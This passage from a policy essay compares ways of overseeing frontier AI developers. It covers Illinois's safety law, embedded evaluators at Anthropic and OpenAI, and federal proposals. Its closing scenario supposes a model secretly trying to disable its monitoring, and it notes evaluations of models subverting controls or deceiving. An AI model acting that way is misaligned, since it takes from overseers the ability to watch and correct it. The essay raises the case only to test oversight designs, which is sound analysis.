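If the companies stay private, the strongest checks so far come from the states. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* sets out the timetable:

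- **From January 1, 2027,** companies have to disclose who owns them each year, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
- **From January 1, 2028,** the large developers have to hire an independent auditor every year. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary. Companies also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

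None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. Illinois will still go further than New York, which requires a developer to be audited only once, when it first becomes large enough to fall under the law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

The auditor checks whether a company follows a safety framework that the company wrote itself, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The company also hires the auditor, so the oversight is not fully independent. TechNet, an industry group, objects that auditors will have to make "highly subjective determinations" because there are no national standards for AI safety. This is a fair point, but it is also a reason to write the standards.

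Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The maximum penalty is about 0.0002% of Anthropic's value at its offer price. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act. Its main duties concern plans, reports and audits, and do not include official approval before a company trains or releases a model. Once in force, the act should improve disclosure, but it gives companies little reason to slow down.

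### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. Neither promise is legally binding, but both companies have begun to carry them out.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

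OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on November 16. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will analyse models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

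OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders far more access than they had a year ago, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the outside groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

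The rule about contact matters because in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an employee with a warning might now hesitate to pass it to an evaluator.

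The companies and the evaluators have also argued about who decides what to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

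Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. The companies choose their evaluators, can decline to invite them back, and still decide for themselves whether to train or release a model.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's blueprint

On September 29 President Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits the companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has praised the industry's "self-policing". By December its most visible results were the evaluator programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies had promised more than two weeks before signing. The accord may have more effect on companies that had not already made such promises.

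OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on June 2, 2026, would have Congress give permanent powers and money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before public release. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine models that companies use internally. The blueprint also supports annual audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

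These duties would go beyond Illinois's law in some ways, and national standards would answer TechNet's objection. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a government could weaken oversight just by underfunding CAISI.

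The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Companies would then have one set of rules, but the main job of checking them would pass from state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, to a federal centre. That centre sits under a member of his cabinet and already reports informally to the White House. The blueprint is a proposal and binds nobody, including OpenAI.

### Five options compared

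The national laboratory in the table below comes from Schneier and Sanders's August plan, and the centralized project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse's paper. The soft nationalization column covers what the government does now, including its voluntary review of new models. The last column combines Illinois's law with the companies' pledges.

| Safeguard | Mainly affects | Sanders stake | National laboratory | Centralized project | Soft nationalization | Private ownership with audits |
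|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate that does not reward being first | Racing | Partly; public directors may put safety first | Yes; it could stop pursuing AGI | No; the aim is to beat rivals | No | No |
| Budget that does not depend on AI revenue | Racing | No | Yes, if Congress pays | Yes | For officials, not companies | For state officials, not auditors |
| Separate safety regulator | Both | Left to other laws | Supervision by Congress | Board with binding power | No; officials are also customers | State agencies that cannot block a model |
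| Secure tenure for the regulator | Both | Doubtful since *Slaughter* | Not specified | No, since *Slaughter* | No | For state officials |
| Outside inspectors with access to unreleased systems | Disclosure | Left to other laws | Not specified | Board members and auditors | Voluntary review before release | Voluntary pilots |
| Compulsory incident reports to the legislature | Disclosure | Left to other laws | Not specified | Only twice-yearly inspectors' reports | No | To state officials, from 2028 |
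| Protected channels for staff | Disclosure | Left to other laws | Civil-service law | Yes, with a panel that must respond | For some contractors | In Illinois, from 2028 |
| Narrow classification | Disclosure | Left to other laws | Yes; it favours open models | Unlikely | No; some tests are classified | Mostly |

The national laboratory would have the least reason to race, but its supporters say little about who would inspect it. The centralized project has the most detailed checks but also the most dangerous mandate. Congress could combine the two, for example by giving a national laboratory Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules. Soft nationalization gives officials considerable power over the companies but gives outsiders few ways to see how officials use it.

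### A dangerous model and a rival six months behind

Suppose an inspector at a national laboratory discovers that a new model, which the staff already use for research, has been secretly trying to disable its monitoring. Fixing the model will take at least eight months, and a rival will probably have an equally capable one in six.

The laboratory's director can stop the work. If the director refuses, the inspector can appeal to the department that runs the laboratory and finally to the president. Congress can hold hearings at once, but a law to cut off funding needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The inspector can order a halt only if Congress has granted that power, and even then the president could dismiss the inspector. The director would lose no sales by waiting, which makes a voluntary halt more likely than at a company. But if the rival is Google or xAI,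 the director knows that a halt will leave the more capable system in private hands.

Under the centralized project, a technician could get the model's training halted the same day. The Board would have to decide separately whether to withdraw its earlier approval for using the model in research. In this case the rival is probably Chinese, and the president has the strongest motive to overrule the Board. He could dismiss the members who voted to stop, or perhaps ignore them and wait for someone to sue.

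Under the Sanders stake, a company owns the model, and the Commission might never hear about it. If the public's directors did find out, they could block a new plan that came to a vote, but they would need support from some private owners to halt existing work or replace the chief executive.

Under soft nationalization, officials could probably delay a release within days, as they did when they restricted access to Fable 5. They would find it harder to stop the company's own staff from using the model unless a contract or an order covered internal use. The Pentagon might also be waiting for the model, and then the officials best placed to stop the work would want it to continue.

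If the company is private and has only auditors and evaluators, the chief executive decides. An embedded evaluator could raise the alarm and later publish a report, perhaps with parts removed. An Illinois auditor might not see the problem until the next annual audit. A state attorney general could sue, but the case would probably last longer than the six-month lead. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the chief executive would still decide, because the federal centre could advise against a release but not prevent it.

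None of these people can make a Chinese rival wait. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if the Board found the danger credible and lasting, the United States should tell China that it had paused, show it evidence of what the model could do, and propose a treaty. A rival that feared the same fault in its own model might then slow down too. If the inspector's findings were classified, though, someone in the government would first have to approve sharing them with a rival.
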